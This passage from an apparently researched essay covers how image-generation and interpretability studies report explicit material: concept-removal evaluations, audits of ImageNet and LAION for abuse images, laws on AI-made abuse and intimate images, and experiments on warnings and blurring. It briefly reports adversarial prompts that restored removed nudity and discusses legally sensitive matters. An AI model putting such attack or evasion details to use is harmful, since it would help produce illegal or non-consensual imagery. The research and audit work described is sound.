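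False alarms can make a good method look worse than it is. Suppose NudeNet catches every nude but also flags 2 per cent of harmless pictures. About 90 of Gandikota and colleagues' 134 remaining images would then be false alarms, and the true reduction would be 94 per cent, not 83. Missed nudes are more worrying. An edited generator may draw bodies so distorted that the detector misses them, although a person would still find them explicit.

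Gandikota and colleagues partly checked this. They noticed that NudeNet often falsely detected male genitals, looked through the results by hand, and concluded that their method had removed male genitals completely. They reported this in a footnote, without saying how many images they had checked. This is still a good way to report on explicit material, because readers don't have to look at the images themselves. A full check would also have covered the other body parts and a sample of the images that NudeNet had classified as clean.

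To test whether they had removed the styles of five artists, the researchers asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the artist. Imitations from the original generator averaged 3.21, and pictures made after the removal averaged 1.12. The same design would have suited nudity, but the researchers did not use it there, possibly because a panel would have had to look at hundreds of nudes, which a detector can do without harm.

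The number of pictures is a good reason to use detectors. *Empty SPACE* tests Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,427 prompts. Assuming one picture per prompt, the reported rates imply that the unmodified generator alone produced about 2,245 nude images. The paper compares it with twelve edited or guided versions, most of which also produced many. Few of these pictures can have any value for a human reader, and it would be cruel to make someone sort them all.

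### Black rectangles and missing pictures

*Empty SPACE* is the most open of these papers about how it treats explicit figures. The researchers write in the ethics statement that they censored the images "to comply with community standards", and later that they covered nudity with black rectangles throughout. Several figures show outputs from the original generator, a rival method and the new method side by side for the same prompt.

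The rectangles covering nudity in the figures do little to weaken the main claim, that the removal worked. If it did, the picture made afterwards is harmless and can appear uncovered, so readers can see for themselves that the woman is dressed, that she has two arms and that the picture still matches the prompt. The covered picture only has to show that the original generator drew nudity, which nobody disputes. Removal of nudity is unusual in this respect, because in a study of a sensitive feature the explicit picture is itself the finding.

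Covering parts of pictures does more harm to comparisons with rival methods. If a rival's picture has a black rectangle and the new method's picture has none, readers will conclude that the rival failed. The rectangle could cover an explicit nude or only a low neckline, and the researchers who placed it benefit if the rival appears to fail. They could state in a short caption what each rectangle covers, or have a colleague who doesn't know which method made which picture place the rectangles.

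A black rectangle also hides drawing errors. Readers should know if a rival method has produced a melted torso instead of a nude one, because that is a different kind of failure. *Empty SPACE* measures damage to picture quality, but only on prompts unrelated to nudity. In its test on a third generator, Juggernaut-XL, moving from the mildest setting to the strongest reduced the number of nude images from 48 to 19 but worsened the quality measure from 0.004 to 0.011. For the prompts that used to produce nudes, only the uncovered pictures show what the damage looks like.

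The papers by Gandikota and colleagues and by Cywiński and Deja report their results on nudity mainly as numbers and charts, and their pages of examples show painters' styles, animals and everyday objects. Neither text contains a content warning or mentions covering anything. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) likewise prints butterflies, jellyfish, dogs and waterfalls in various styles, each with its prompt and its seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Anyone with the same generator can use these to remake a picture. The I2P prompts also come with seeds, so authors could print the prompt and seed for a nude picture and let doubtful readers remake it in private.

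Harmless examples show that a method can remove something, but not that it removes nudity for the right reason. Cywiński and Deja recommend their method because people can inspect the chosen features before suppressing them. They show heatmaps of the features for bears, cats and rabbits, and report that one feature they selected to remove cats also helps draw dogs' heads. They apparently neither show any of the 205 features for nudity nor mention leaving them out.

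This matters because a detector would also find no nudity if the generator had stopped drawing women. Some of the 205 features might respond to skin, others to beds, long hair or female faces. To let readers check without seeing a nude, the researchers could show what the features respond to in clothed photographs, or ask the edited generator for a hundred female doctors and count how many it draws. *Empty SPACE* includes pictures of people in various professions, generated after the removal, for roughly this purpose. *Disentangled Sparse Representations* uses a scatter plot in which the activity for naked women, naked men and ordinary captions forms separate groups of dots. The plot supports the claim that the autoencoder distinguishes these subjects, without showing readers an upsetting image.

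In Cywiński and Deja's own work, pictures corrected a misleading score. They attacked their method with prompts designed to bring removed objects back, and a classifier's results suggested that the attacks often succeeded. The pictures showed that the objects were still missing. Because nothing had replaced them, the classifier's labels were more or less random, and some happened to match the removed object. Cywiński and Deja could print these pictures freely because the objects were trees, statues, buildings and flames. If the same thing had happened with nudity, authors who printed only scores would have reported that the removal had failed when it had worked.

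A picture made from an ordinary prompt cannot show whether nudity has been removed for good. Cywiński and Deja report a test in which an attacker adjusts each prompt to try to make the generator produce nudity again. Gandikota and colleagues' edited model produced nudity for 20 per cent of the prompts without the attack and 76 per cent with it. For Cywiński and Deja's method, the figures were 0 and 1.4 per cent. A figure showing four clothed people would have looked equally convincing for both methods, so the counts are better evidence of removal than any picture, covered or not.

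Covering the figures doesn't prevent misuse either. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that someone could use their method to promote the content it was meant to block.

### Loab and the pictures an artist held back

Pushing a generator away from one thing does not determine what it will draw instead. In September 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, published a series of pictures of a haggard woman called Loab. Swanson said Loab first appeared in response to a negative prompt, which asks a generator for the opposite of the words supplied. Those words described a meaningless logo and nothing violent. When Swanson combined the picture of Loab with others, many of the results were gory, and Loab kept reappearing in them.

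Gandikota and colleagues' formula also steers a generator away from a subject without specifying what to draw instead, whereas *Empty SPACE* specifies a replacement, such as a clothed woman. Loab is a reason to check what a generator draws after a subject is removed, even when a detector finds no nudity.

Swanson reportedly withheld the goriest pictures and told the public so. Readers lost little, because the interesting claim was that the same woman kept coming back, and milder pictures could show that just as well. Swanson also declined to name the generator, reportedly to avoid encouraging others to make gore with it. This omission was more serious, because nobody could repeat the experiment without knowing which generator was used. Swanson gave no count of how many combinations had produced the woman and how many had not, so readers could not tell a real pattern from a few dozen striking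 pictures chosen from thousands.

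## Images that are illegal to make or hold

Swanson could choose which pictures of Loab to publish because gore is usually legal to make and keep. But in most countries it is a crime to make or hold a sexual image of a child, even if nobody else sees it. People who audit image datasets have dealt with illegal photographs for years, and their reports show what a researcher can still publish.

### Two audits that involved looking

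In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited ImageNet, one of the two collections that supplied dataset examples for CLIP on OpenAI's Microscope. They ran an NSFW classifier over it and checked the highest-scoring classes by hand. They found about 60 photographs that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals or had been taken of women without their consent, including upskirt photographs. Using a face-search website, they could easily identify the people in many such pictures, including teachers, medical workers and professors.

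They told only the curators how many people they had identified and where in ImageNet the pictures were, because publicity might send others looking. But they also released a file with details of 61 photographs from the hand search, without explaining whether it includes any of those people. If it does, readers can use it to find some of the pictures the researchers wanted to keep obscure. They could have sent the file to the curators and published only the total.

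The audit matters for anyone who publishes dataset examples, because nine ImageNet photographs that strongly activate a feature for bare skin are much more likely to include one taken by a voyeur than nine chosen at random. An open licence doesn't solve this because, as Prabhu and Birhane point out, it covers copyright but not the consent of the person photographed.

Birhane and colleagues reported on LAION-400M using word counts as well as blurred screenshots. They took every caption containing a search term and checked whether the caption or the image's web address also contained one of seven words, including "porn", "adult" and "hot". For "nun", 2,761 of 16,766 entries (about 16 per cent) did. For "Latina", 28 per cent did.

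Researchers can make such a count without opening any pictures, but it is easy to get wrong. For example, the caption of an adult-sized nun costume contains "adult". The paper doesn't specify whether the search also matched letters inside longer words. If it did, "hot" would match every "photo". LAION's own label, generated by CLIP, marked only 273 of the 2,761 "nun" entries as NSFW. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the label is unreliable, but the word list could also be at fault. Looking at a random hundred of the images would show which is wrong.

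The researchers looked at the images to prepare their screenshots, and they report nausea and headaches from the work. They also stayed away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images. Anyone who blurs a picture by hand has to open it first, and if it shows the abuse of a child, opening it may already be a crime.

### How Thiel counted images without viewing them

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began auditing LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion captioned image links, around September 2023, as he told Tech Policy Press in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team, like most American institutions, could not legally view abuse images to verify them, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. It relied largely on perceptual hashes instead.

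A perceptual hash is a list of numbers that a program calculates from an image's broad pattern of light and dark. Write h(x) and h(y) for the hashes of two images. In simplified form, the program treats them as copies of the same picture if

| h(x) − h(y) | < t

where the bars stand for the distance between the two lists and t is a small threshold. Resizing or recompressing a photograph barely changes its hash. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, changes completely if a single pixel does, so it finds only exact copies. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images, and a computer can compare a file with their lists without showing anyone either picture. PhotoDNA, the hashing system Thiel used, works this way.

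In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), Thiel (2023) started from entries that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably unsafe and checked them against the hash lists. He then looked for other entries that resembled the matches, and outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, verified candidates. He reports 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* gives a looser figure of "hundreds of known images".

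The true number is probably higher. Hashes find only images that someone has already reported, some links were dead, and the team examined only a small part of the data, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). The confirmed entries alone amount to about one in 5.8 million. At that rate, a small random sample would be very unlikely to contain an illegal image, but a search for the images that most activate a sexual feature draws on the part of the dataset where illegal images are most common.

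Thiel published his method, totals and recommendations, but no images or links. His team reported the links to the Canadian Centre and its American counterpart. Readers can't repeat the count, so they depend on the outside confirmation, which is good evidence because the organisations that gave it could lawfully examine the material and had not written the report. A researcher who suspects that a feature responds to abuse images could ask for the same kind of confirmation.

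### What happened to the datasets

The makers of Tiny Images, which Prabhu and Birhane also criticised, withdrew it after press coverage of the audit. LAION also took its datasets down and told Fortune (2023) that it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them. Its homepage still announced a safety review in January 2024 (Gupta, 2024, *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*). That August it released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. These included the 1,008 from Stanford.

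In 2021, Birhane and colleagues argued for putting LAION-400M under a more restrictive licence rather than withdrawing it, because outsiders can't audit a dataset they can't get and people keep using copies of withdrawn datasets. They cite a study that found hundreds of papers using such datasets after their withdrawal. LAION's response was better than permanent withdrawal because it gave researchers a cleaner version to audit. But openness could not justify leaving the confirmed links online, and the new release did not remove images that people had already downloaded.

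Researchers who collect dataset examples should therefore use the cleaned list or, better, a smaller collection that someone has screened. Even a cleaned list may contain abuse images that no organisation has yet found.

### When a synthesised picture is illegal

Hash lists are little help with feature visualisations, because a newly made picture won't match anything on them. Whether the picture is illegal depends mainly on what it looks like and, under some laws, on its purpose. The table gives the main tests for sexual images of children as the laws state them. How courts would apply some of these tests to AI-made images is still unsettled.

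| Law | How realistic the image must be | Whether research is a defence |
|---|---|---|
| UK, indecent "pseudo-photographs" | It must appear to be a photograph | Possibly for holding or showing it, but not for making it |
| UK, "prohibited images" | Drawings count, if they are pornographic and obscene | A legitimate reason can excuse possession |
| US, child pornography statute | An ordinary viewer would think it showed an actual child, unless it was made to depict an identifiable child | No general exemption |
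| US, obscenity statute on images of children | Drawings count, and the child need not exist | No exemption, but an image with serious scientific value is not obscene |
| EU, 2011 directive on child sexual abuse | "Realistic images" count | Member states may allow scientific uses |

The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph". The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that this includes AI-made images and that creating, possessing or distributing indecent images of this kind of children is already illegal. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the court decided that two photographs visibly taped together were not a pseudo-photograph, because nobody would take the result for a single photograph. It also held that genuine research may be a defence to possessing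 indecent photographs, but that courts should treat such claims sceptically. That defence does not apply to a charge of making an image.

This difference between holding and making creates a problem for feature visualisation, because running activation maximisation makes a picture. But English courts require the maker to know that the result is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A researcher whose harmless prompt unexpectedly produces one may therefore have committed no offence in making it, though running the program again to see how often it happens would be much riskier.

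No reported case seems to concern a feature visualisation, so we can only infer how these tests would apply to one. An unregularised picture that looks like noise would not meet any of them. Older visualisations would probably not pass as photographs either, because of their repeated fragments and strange colours. A picture made with a diffusion model easily could. Regularisers and generators have therefore made feature visualisations more informative but also more likely to break the law.

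An unrealistic image can still be illegal, though. The UK's law on prohibited images covers drawings, but only if a person would reasonably assume they were made mainly for sexual arousal. A crude picture in a technical paper probably wouldn't meet that condition. It might if someone copied it without the surrounding text, although an image's context counts under the law.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban virtual child pornography merely because it appears to show a child. Congress then passed a narrower ban on images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. A defendant charged under this ban can still argue that no actual child was used, unless the image depicts an identifiable child. Nobody knows whether this argument works if the image was made by a model that learned from photographs of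 abuse, as models trained on LAION-5B may have.

Prosecutors can also use the obscenity statute. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images at home, relying on an older ruling that protects private possession of obscene material. The government appealed. Even if the judge was right, the decision would hardly protect images on a university's server or in a paper.

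Under American law, a researcher who finds abuse photographs by accident can have a defence if they held fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed or reported them without letting others see them. A set of nine dataset examples could exceed that limit, and sending the set to a co-author for a second opinion could forfeit the defence.

Birhane and colleagues ask whether people could use a model's weights to smuggle illegal images past detection systems. UK law treats stored data as a photograph if a person can convert it into one, which clearly covers an ordinary image file. It is unsettled whether the law also covers weights from which someone can recover a memorised photograph. The case for covering a feature that only responds to abuse images is weaker still, because the feature need not contain any particular picture.

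### The UK's power to authorise tests

Developers have trouble testing whether their model can generate illegal images, because they are not allowed to generate one. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let the Secretary of State create defences for people authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and under section 255 these two sections took effect two months later.

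However, they don't protect anyone until the government makes regulations and then authorises the tester. A laboratory without an authorisation remains under the ordinary law. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, told the House of Lords that the regulations would need Parliament's approval and that testing would have strict safeguards, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

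The government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Neither section excludes universities, but the definition of testing may not fit interpretability well. Checking whether an image generator can produce abuse images clearly counts as testing. Studying what a neuron in CLIP responds to might not, because CLIP is not an image generator, although inversion can produce images from it. A researcher would do well to settle this in the application.

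The defence can extend to extreme pornography and to non-consensual intimate images of adults, as Hanson (2025) explained in the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The list in section 112 omits some related offences, including a new offence of supplying tools for making intimate images, but the Secretary of State can add them by regulation.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The official text still lists this offence as not in force. "Thing" includes "information in electronic form", which could cover a file of feature directions. According to the government's factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. That assurance should cover a general sparse autoencoder,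 which nobody builds to make such images. It would offer less protection to someone who isolated a feature for abuse images and released code for strengthening it. The offence has defences for crime prevention, the security services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but not for research in general.

### Sexual pictures of identifiable adults

For adults, the law depends mainly on consent. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent, if the publication is meant to cause harm or does cause it. The Act covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", but only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. It exempts matters of public concern and good-faith disclosures for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose.

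The criminal part of the Act can therefore apply to a researcher's figure in principle. The crude inverted images of celebrities from 2024 would probably fall outside it, since few people would mistake them for photographs. The legality of a more realistic image would depend on the scientific exemption, and a court might ask whether naming the person served any scientific purpose. This is an inference, because the exemption is too new to have produced much case law on research.

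Since May 2026, a separate part of the Act has required websites that mainly host material from users to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A site for sharing code or papers could plausibly count, but a journal that selects what it publishes probably does not. A site could therefore have to remove a figure even if its author had committed no crime.

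In England and Wales, it is an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, even if it is never published. The image must appear to be a photograph or film. Sharing one without consent is a separate offence, with a defence of reasonable excuse. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence to make or supply a tool for creating such images, if a reasonable person would think the tool is for that purpose. A reasonable person probably wouldn't think this of a browser for all of a generator's features, but might think it of a tool that combined the generator's nudity features with a box for typing a name. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent.

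From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans "nudification" apps and systems for making sexual abuse images of children. Like the Act's other prohibitions, the ban governs AI systems and binds the companies and people who supply them or use them professionally. A printed figure is not an AI system, so the ban doesn't cover it. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a public demo that undresses people in photographs would be unlikely to qualify, even if a university ran it.

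A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing manipulated images that make a person appear to engage in sexually explicit activities, if the person has not consented and serious harm is likely. Nudity alone may not count as such an activity. The directive also requires respect for the freedom of the arts and sciences. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law, but some national laws may already be stricter, so researchers who publish in the EU need to check them.

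The 2026 Act also covers some images of sexual violence between adults. It makes it an offence to possess or publish pornographic images that show strangulation explicitly and realistically, if a reasonable viewer would think the people were real. The published text marks this offence as not yet in force. People with a legitimate reason for possessing an image have a defence, as do those with a legitimate reason for publishing it to the people who received it. Showing such an image to two reviewers might therefore be easier to justify than putting it on an open website.

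### Evidence that needs no illegal image

Replacing human viewers with a detector doesn't solve the legal problem, because the generator still makes every image. Using a detector to count nudity in a generator's output spares people from looking at thousands of pictures, but if the nude images are of children, making them may already be a crime before any are counted. Covering an image before publication doesn't solve the problem either, because the image has already been made.

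Testing a feature with written words is safer than testing it with images. Goh and colleagues measured how a CLIP neuron responded to words about terrorism, and a researcher could do the same with non-graphic words about abuse. This would show an association between the feature and abuse without showing what kind of photograph activates the feature.

Lawful photographs can narrow the answer further. Suppose a feature seems to respond to sexual images of children. Write a for its average activation on ordinary photographs of clothed adults, b for lawful nude photographs of adults and c for ordinary photographs of clothed children. A researcher can measure all three. If b is high and c is no higher than a, the feature probably responds to nudity in general, which makes the alarming label doubtful. But the claim that it responds specially to the combination depends on

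d − b − c + a

where d is its average activation on abuse images. Without d, the researcher cannot establish the claim.

The nude photographs for such a test should come from consenting adults. Prabhu and Birhane suggest paying people for pictures to replace those taken without consent, but they worry that only rich institutions could afford it and that mostly poor people would pose. Testing one feature takes far fewer pictures than training a model, so it would cost less, but the people who pose might still be mostly poor.

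An organisation that lawfully holds abuse images could supply the missing number. The researcher would send it the model and the feature's index, and it would run the model on the images on its own computers and return the average activation. The UK government's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files from police investigations that could be used for such a test, though the police would need a legal basis and a good reason to do so. The organisation should also test the lawful photographs on the same system, so that differences in image quality or software don't distort the comparison.

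The paper could then report the four averages, the number of images behind each, who ran the test and that no example exists for readers to see. It should normally leave out the feature's number. For most sensitive features, readers can use that number to check the missing images in private, but here doing so might be a crime, and someone might use the number to make more images. The authors could give the number to the organisation that ran the test and to the model's developer, who can then look for the feature in later versions.

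## Experiments on content warnings, blurring and greyscale

Most sensitive pictures are legal to publish, so authors more often have to decide whether to add a warning, cover the picture or blur it. Psychologists have tested these protections on social media users and content moderators. The results are mostly disappointing, since warnings hardly change how upset people are by what they see, and a blur that leaves a photograph recognisable doesn't seem to help much either. However, none of these experiments used feature visualisations, and most measured average distress, though reducing it is not the only reason to warn readers.

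### What a warning changes

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of 12 studies. They defined a trigger warning as a notice that the coming material might stir up memories or emotions from past experiences. They write in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that the studies had over 7,000 participants and that nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

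The table gives each effect as d, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups divided by the standard deviation. The effects come from the 2022 preprint, as summarised in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. The study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
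| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding written material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that a randomly chosen warned person is more anxious beforehand than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 62% of the time. For distress afterwards, the figure is 51%, which is close to chance. Warnings may even attract people to the content. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* describes one study in which participants choosing between articles more often picked those with warnings.

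These findings apply only partly to a warning at the top of a paper. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* notes that the meta-analysis left out general notices such as film age ratings. OpenAI's 2021 warning that its discussion of CLIP neurons "may be disturbing to some readers" is arguably closer to a general notice. Participants in the studies had also volunteered for an experiment, and people who dread such material may not have signed up. Consent forms often mention distressing content, so some of the "unwarned" participants had probably received some warning.

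The finding on understanding is reassuring for authors, since it suggests that a warning doesn't stop people from following a text. But it comes from three studies, which don't show whether a warning affects how people interpret a figure.

Warnings can matter for reasons other than trauma. According to The Mental Elf, many First Nations communities in Australia consider it important to be warned before seeing images of people who have died, because such images can violate cultural prohibitions as well as cause distress. Some people in dataset examples may have died, and an author who took the photographs from a web collection would rarely know.

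### Covers that a click removes

Instagram covers some photographs with a blur and a short warning, which users can remove. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi found that 80 to 85 per cent of participants said they would uncover such a photograph or did so. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered. In *To look or not to look* (2024), Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi got similar results with a series of photographs, which many participants kept uncovering.

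In the first study in *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023), 263 people browsed an imitation Instagram feed for five minutes and came across about 20 covered photographs each. On average, participants uncovered 70.7 per cent of the photographs. Just over half uncovered every one, and 94.7 per cent uncovered at least one. These figures exclude 34 people who thought the task required them to uncover the photographs.

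Readers of a paper might uncover images more often, because they have a claim to check, or less often, because the text already describes the figure. Either way, a cover does little to protect the people in a photograph if most readers remove it.

The covers themselves also made people slightly more anxious. In a second study, with 203 people, half saw 20 Instagram-style covers that they couldn't remove, and the others saw plain grey rectangles. Anxiety rose only in the Instagram group. Among those who believed the covers hid something unpleasant, it rose by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 6 to 24, but it hardly changed among people who believed the same about the grey rectangles. The Instagram covers combined a warning with a blurred picture, so it's unclear from this study which of the two made people anxious. A paper with one or two covered figures would presumably cause less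 anxiety than 20 covers in a row.

In the third study, 220 people saw 20 unpleasant photographs, and half of the people saw a cover for five seconds before each one. Anxiety rose by about the same amount in both groups, which is good evidence that the covers did not prepare people for the photographs. The study did not test the value of being able to refuse to look, because the photographs appeared automatically.

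The better argument for covers is that they let people choose not to look. In the first study, about 14 of the 263 people uncovered nothing, and nearly half left at least one photograph covered. We can learn little from a group average about whether those people were glad to have the choice. Readers on a train or in a shared office may also want to hide a picture from people nearby, even if they wouldn't find it very upsetting themselves. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026), people with experience of self-harm content said that blurring and warnings let them choose whether to look, but that a warning had to name self-harm or suicide to be effective.

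*Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that briefly describing a hidden photograph made neither the screen covering it nor the photograph itself more distressing. Most people still uncovered the photograph. Futurism's *Trigger Warning Have a Weird Effect on People, New Paper Finds* covers a seven-day study in which people opened about 90 per cent of the content with warnings that they came across in daily life. In the article, Bridgland suggests that short, vague warnings make people want to find out what they are missing.

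The meta-analysis found little difference between vague and specific warnings, so a more precise warning probably won't make a picture less upsetting. But it would help readers decide whether to look, especially if it made clear that the picture shows a real person.

### Blur and greyscale for people who have to look

Content moderators can't decline to look at disturbing images, so their employers have tried making the images milder. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested greyscale and blurring on moderators at Google during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. At the end of each period, they rated their positive and negative moods on a standard questionnaire.

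*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on greyscale and blurring. It reports that greyscale improved positive mood, blurring worsened it, and neither changed negative mood. Moderators said the blur was frustrating to work with. The comparison was between earlier and later weeks, so a different mix of images, or an expectation that greyscale would help, could explain part of the change.

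*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six designs, using paid online workers instead of professional moderators. Each worker sorted nine images (three sexual, three violent and three safe), then answered questions about their mood and how it would feel to do this as a job. Two groups had a fixed blur. Three others started with a strong blur: one group could reduce it with a slider, another could clear small areas permanently by clicking, and the third could clear small areas temporarily by hovering. The percentages in the paper imply groups of roughly 30 to 40 people.

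| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Workers who would feel "emotionally drained" (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40 |
| Medium fixed blur | −11.5 | 30 |
| Strong fixed blur | −26.9 | 19 |
| Slider | −4.5 | 36 |
| Click | −1.6 | 51 |
| Hover | +0.4 | 18 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the unblurred images and the three adjustable designs, and none of the designs significantly changed how long the task took. Das and colleagues recommend hovering, which significantly reduced expected exhaustion. The slider significantly improved positive mood. But comfort and the balance of good and bad feelings did not differ significantly, and negative mood barely changed. With six designs and many measures, one or two significant results could easily be due to chance. The exhaustion ratings were also predictions about how workers would feel in a job,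 made after they had seen nine images.

The workers in the clicking condition had to click repeatedly to clear a picture bit by bit, while a covered figure in an online paper needs only one click, so the high value for clicking may not apply to click-to-reveal figures. A hover design would suit a covered figure better than a fixed blur because readers could inspect the part that matters to the argument, but it would not work in print.

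### A larger test from 2026

Lewitzka and colleagues ran the most careful test of fixed blur and greyscale. In their first study, they randomly assigned 309 people to see the same 32 photographs, 24 of them unpleasant, in unmodified, greyscale or blurred form, and asked them which ones broke Facebook's rules. The researchers measured participants' mood and anxiety before and after this task. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the photographs came to mind involuntarily.

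The task made people feel worse, and neither blur nor greyscale made a difference. For anxiety, positive mood and negative mood, the data were about 17 to 25 times more likely if the three versions had the same effect than if they did not. The blurred group had about 42 per cent more unwanted memories than the unmodified group, but the confidence interval ran from 6 per cent fewer to 112 per cent more. The researchers suspect that people mentally filled in what the blur hid. Participants said they put a lot of effort into imagining the details, but the study can't show that this cancelled out any benefit from blurring.

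In the second study, 365 people chose which version to see, and 70 per cent chose the unmodified photographs. About half of these said they wanted to judge the images accurately, and a sceptical reader would want to see a figure uncovered for the same reason. Most people who chose blur or greyscale said it had reduced the impact, but the group got no measurable benefit and rated their unwanted memories as more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had made that choice.

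*HateBuffer* (2025) found the same mismatch with text. Softening hateful posts did not improve its 80 participants' mood or reduce their fatigue, though they believed it helped. Authors who ask readers whether they like a blurred figure may therefore learn little about whether the blurring protects them.

The result applies only to blurs that hide details but leave the subject recognisable. When pilot participants could not identify a blurred photograph, Lewitzka and colleagues replaced it or changed the blur. In the final versions, people judged the clearest cases almost equally well in all three formats. Das and colleagues' strong blur hid much more, and fewer workers expected to feel drained, but accuracy fell by 27 points. A blur may have to hide what a picture shows before it spares viewers much distress. The same blur would probably hinder a reader checking a feature more than a moderator,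 because moderators only need to recognise a category such as violence, whereas the reader may need to tell blood from beetroot juice.

Greyscale has a similar drawback when colour is part of the evidence. Readers would find it harder to tell whether the invented feature 2071 responds to red smears or to smears of any colour. Lewitzka and colleagues also suggest that someone who sees a spilled liquid in black and white may assume it is blood. If so, greyscale could make a mistaken label such as "bleeding wound" more convincing. These experiments altered whole pictures, so they don't show how people react to a black rectangle over one part, which is how *Empty SPACE* censored its nudes.

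### Moderators and researchers who see many images

Repeated exposure is a more serious danger than seeing a single figure. Moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but Das and colleagues write that nobody knows how common the disorder is among them. Lewitzka and colleagues estimate that a moderator sees about 700 to 2,000 difficult items a day. Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for OpenAI's study of CLIP neurons, therefore saw one or two days' worth, and many of those images were harmless.

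Researchers still have reason to be careful. Das and colleagues mention that people doing the fairly mild task of labelling news articles for the Linguistic Data Consortium reported nightmares. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) cites work on how distressing material harms people who study online extremism. None of this shows how often interpretability researchers are affected.

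Pleasant breaks may not be enough to prevent the harm. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts, and some saw baby animals or landscapes during their breaks. The pictures had little effect, and people who had worked as moderators for longer had a worse experience of the task. This doesn't prove that the harm accumulates, because long-serving moderators may differ from newer ones in other ways. But a laboratory can easily limit how many images each person sees by sampling the images and sharing the work. A hover tool might also help, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

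### Photographs and distorted pictures

A distorted picture may upset viewers less than a photograph. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an experiment in which Besançon and colleagues altered photographs of surgery, for example by adding a blue tint or a watercolour effect. Most alterations made the photographs less repulsive. However, each viewer saw both versions and may have guessed which one they were supposed to find milder.

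About half the images that Das and colleagues collected were cartoons or otherwise synthetic, but they don't report whether these upset people less than the photographs did. An older visualisation of an injury is probably easier to look at than a photograph of one, but a realistic picture made with a diffusion model may not be.

Researchers could test this directly by picturing the same violent feature with photographs, an older visualisation and a realistic generated image. They would show each person one kind of picture, with or without a cover, and measure mood before and after. They should let people decline to look and count how many decline, because forcing everyone to look would again leave out the people a cover may help most.

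## Experiments on what readers learn from feature images

Withholding a picture is a loss to science, and researchers have measured part of that loss. They showed people pictures of what a neuron responds to and tested how well those people could predict its behaviour. None of the experiments tested sensitive features separately, so the results show only what readers lose when ordinary pictures are missing.

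### Predicting which photograph excites a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test on the inner layers of a network. Participants had to pick which of two photographs strongly activated a chosen neuron. One photograph came from the top of the neuron's range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. Some trials had no reference pictures. In the others, participants also saw 18 references, nine that activated the neuron most and nine that activated it least. These were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method.

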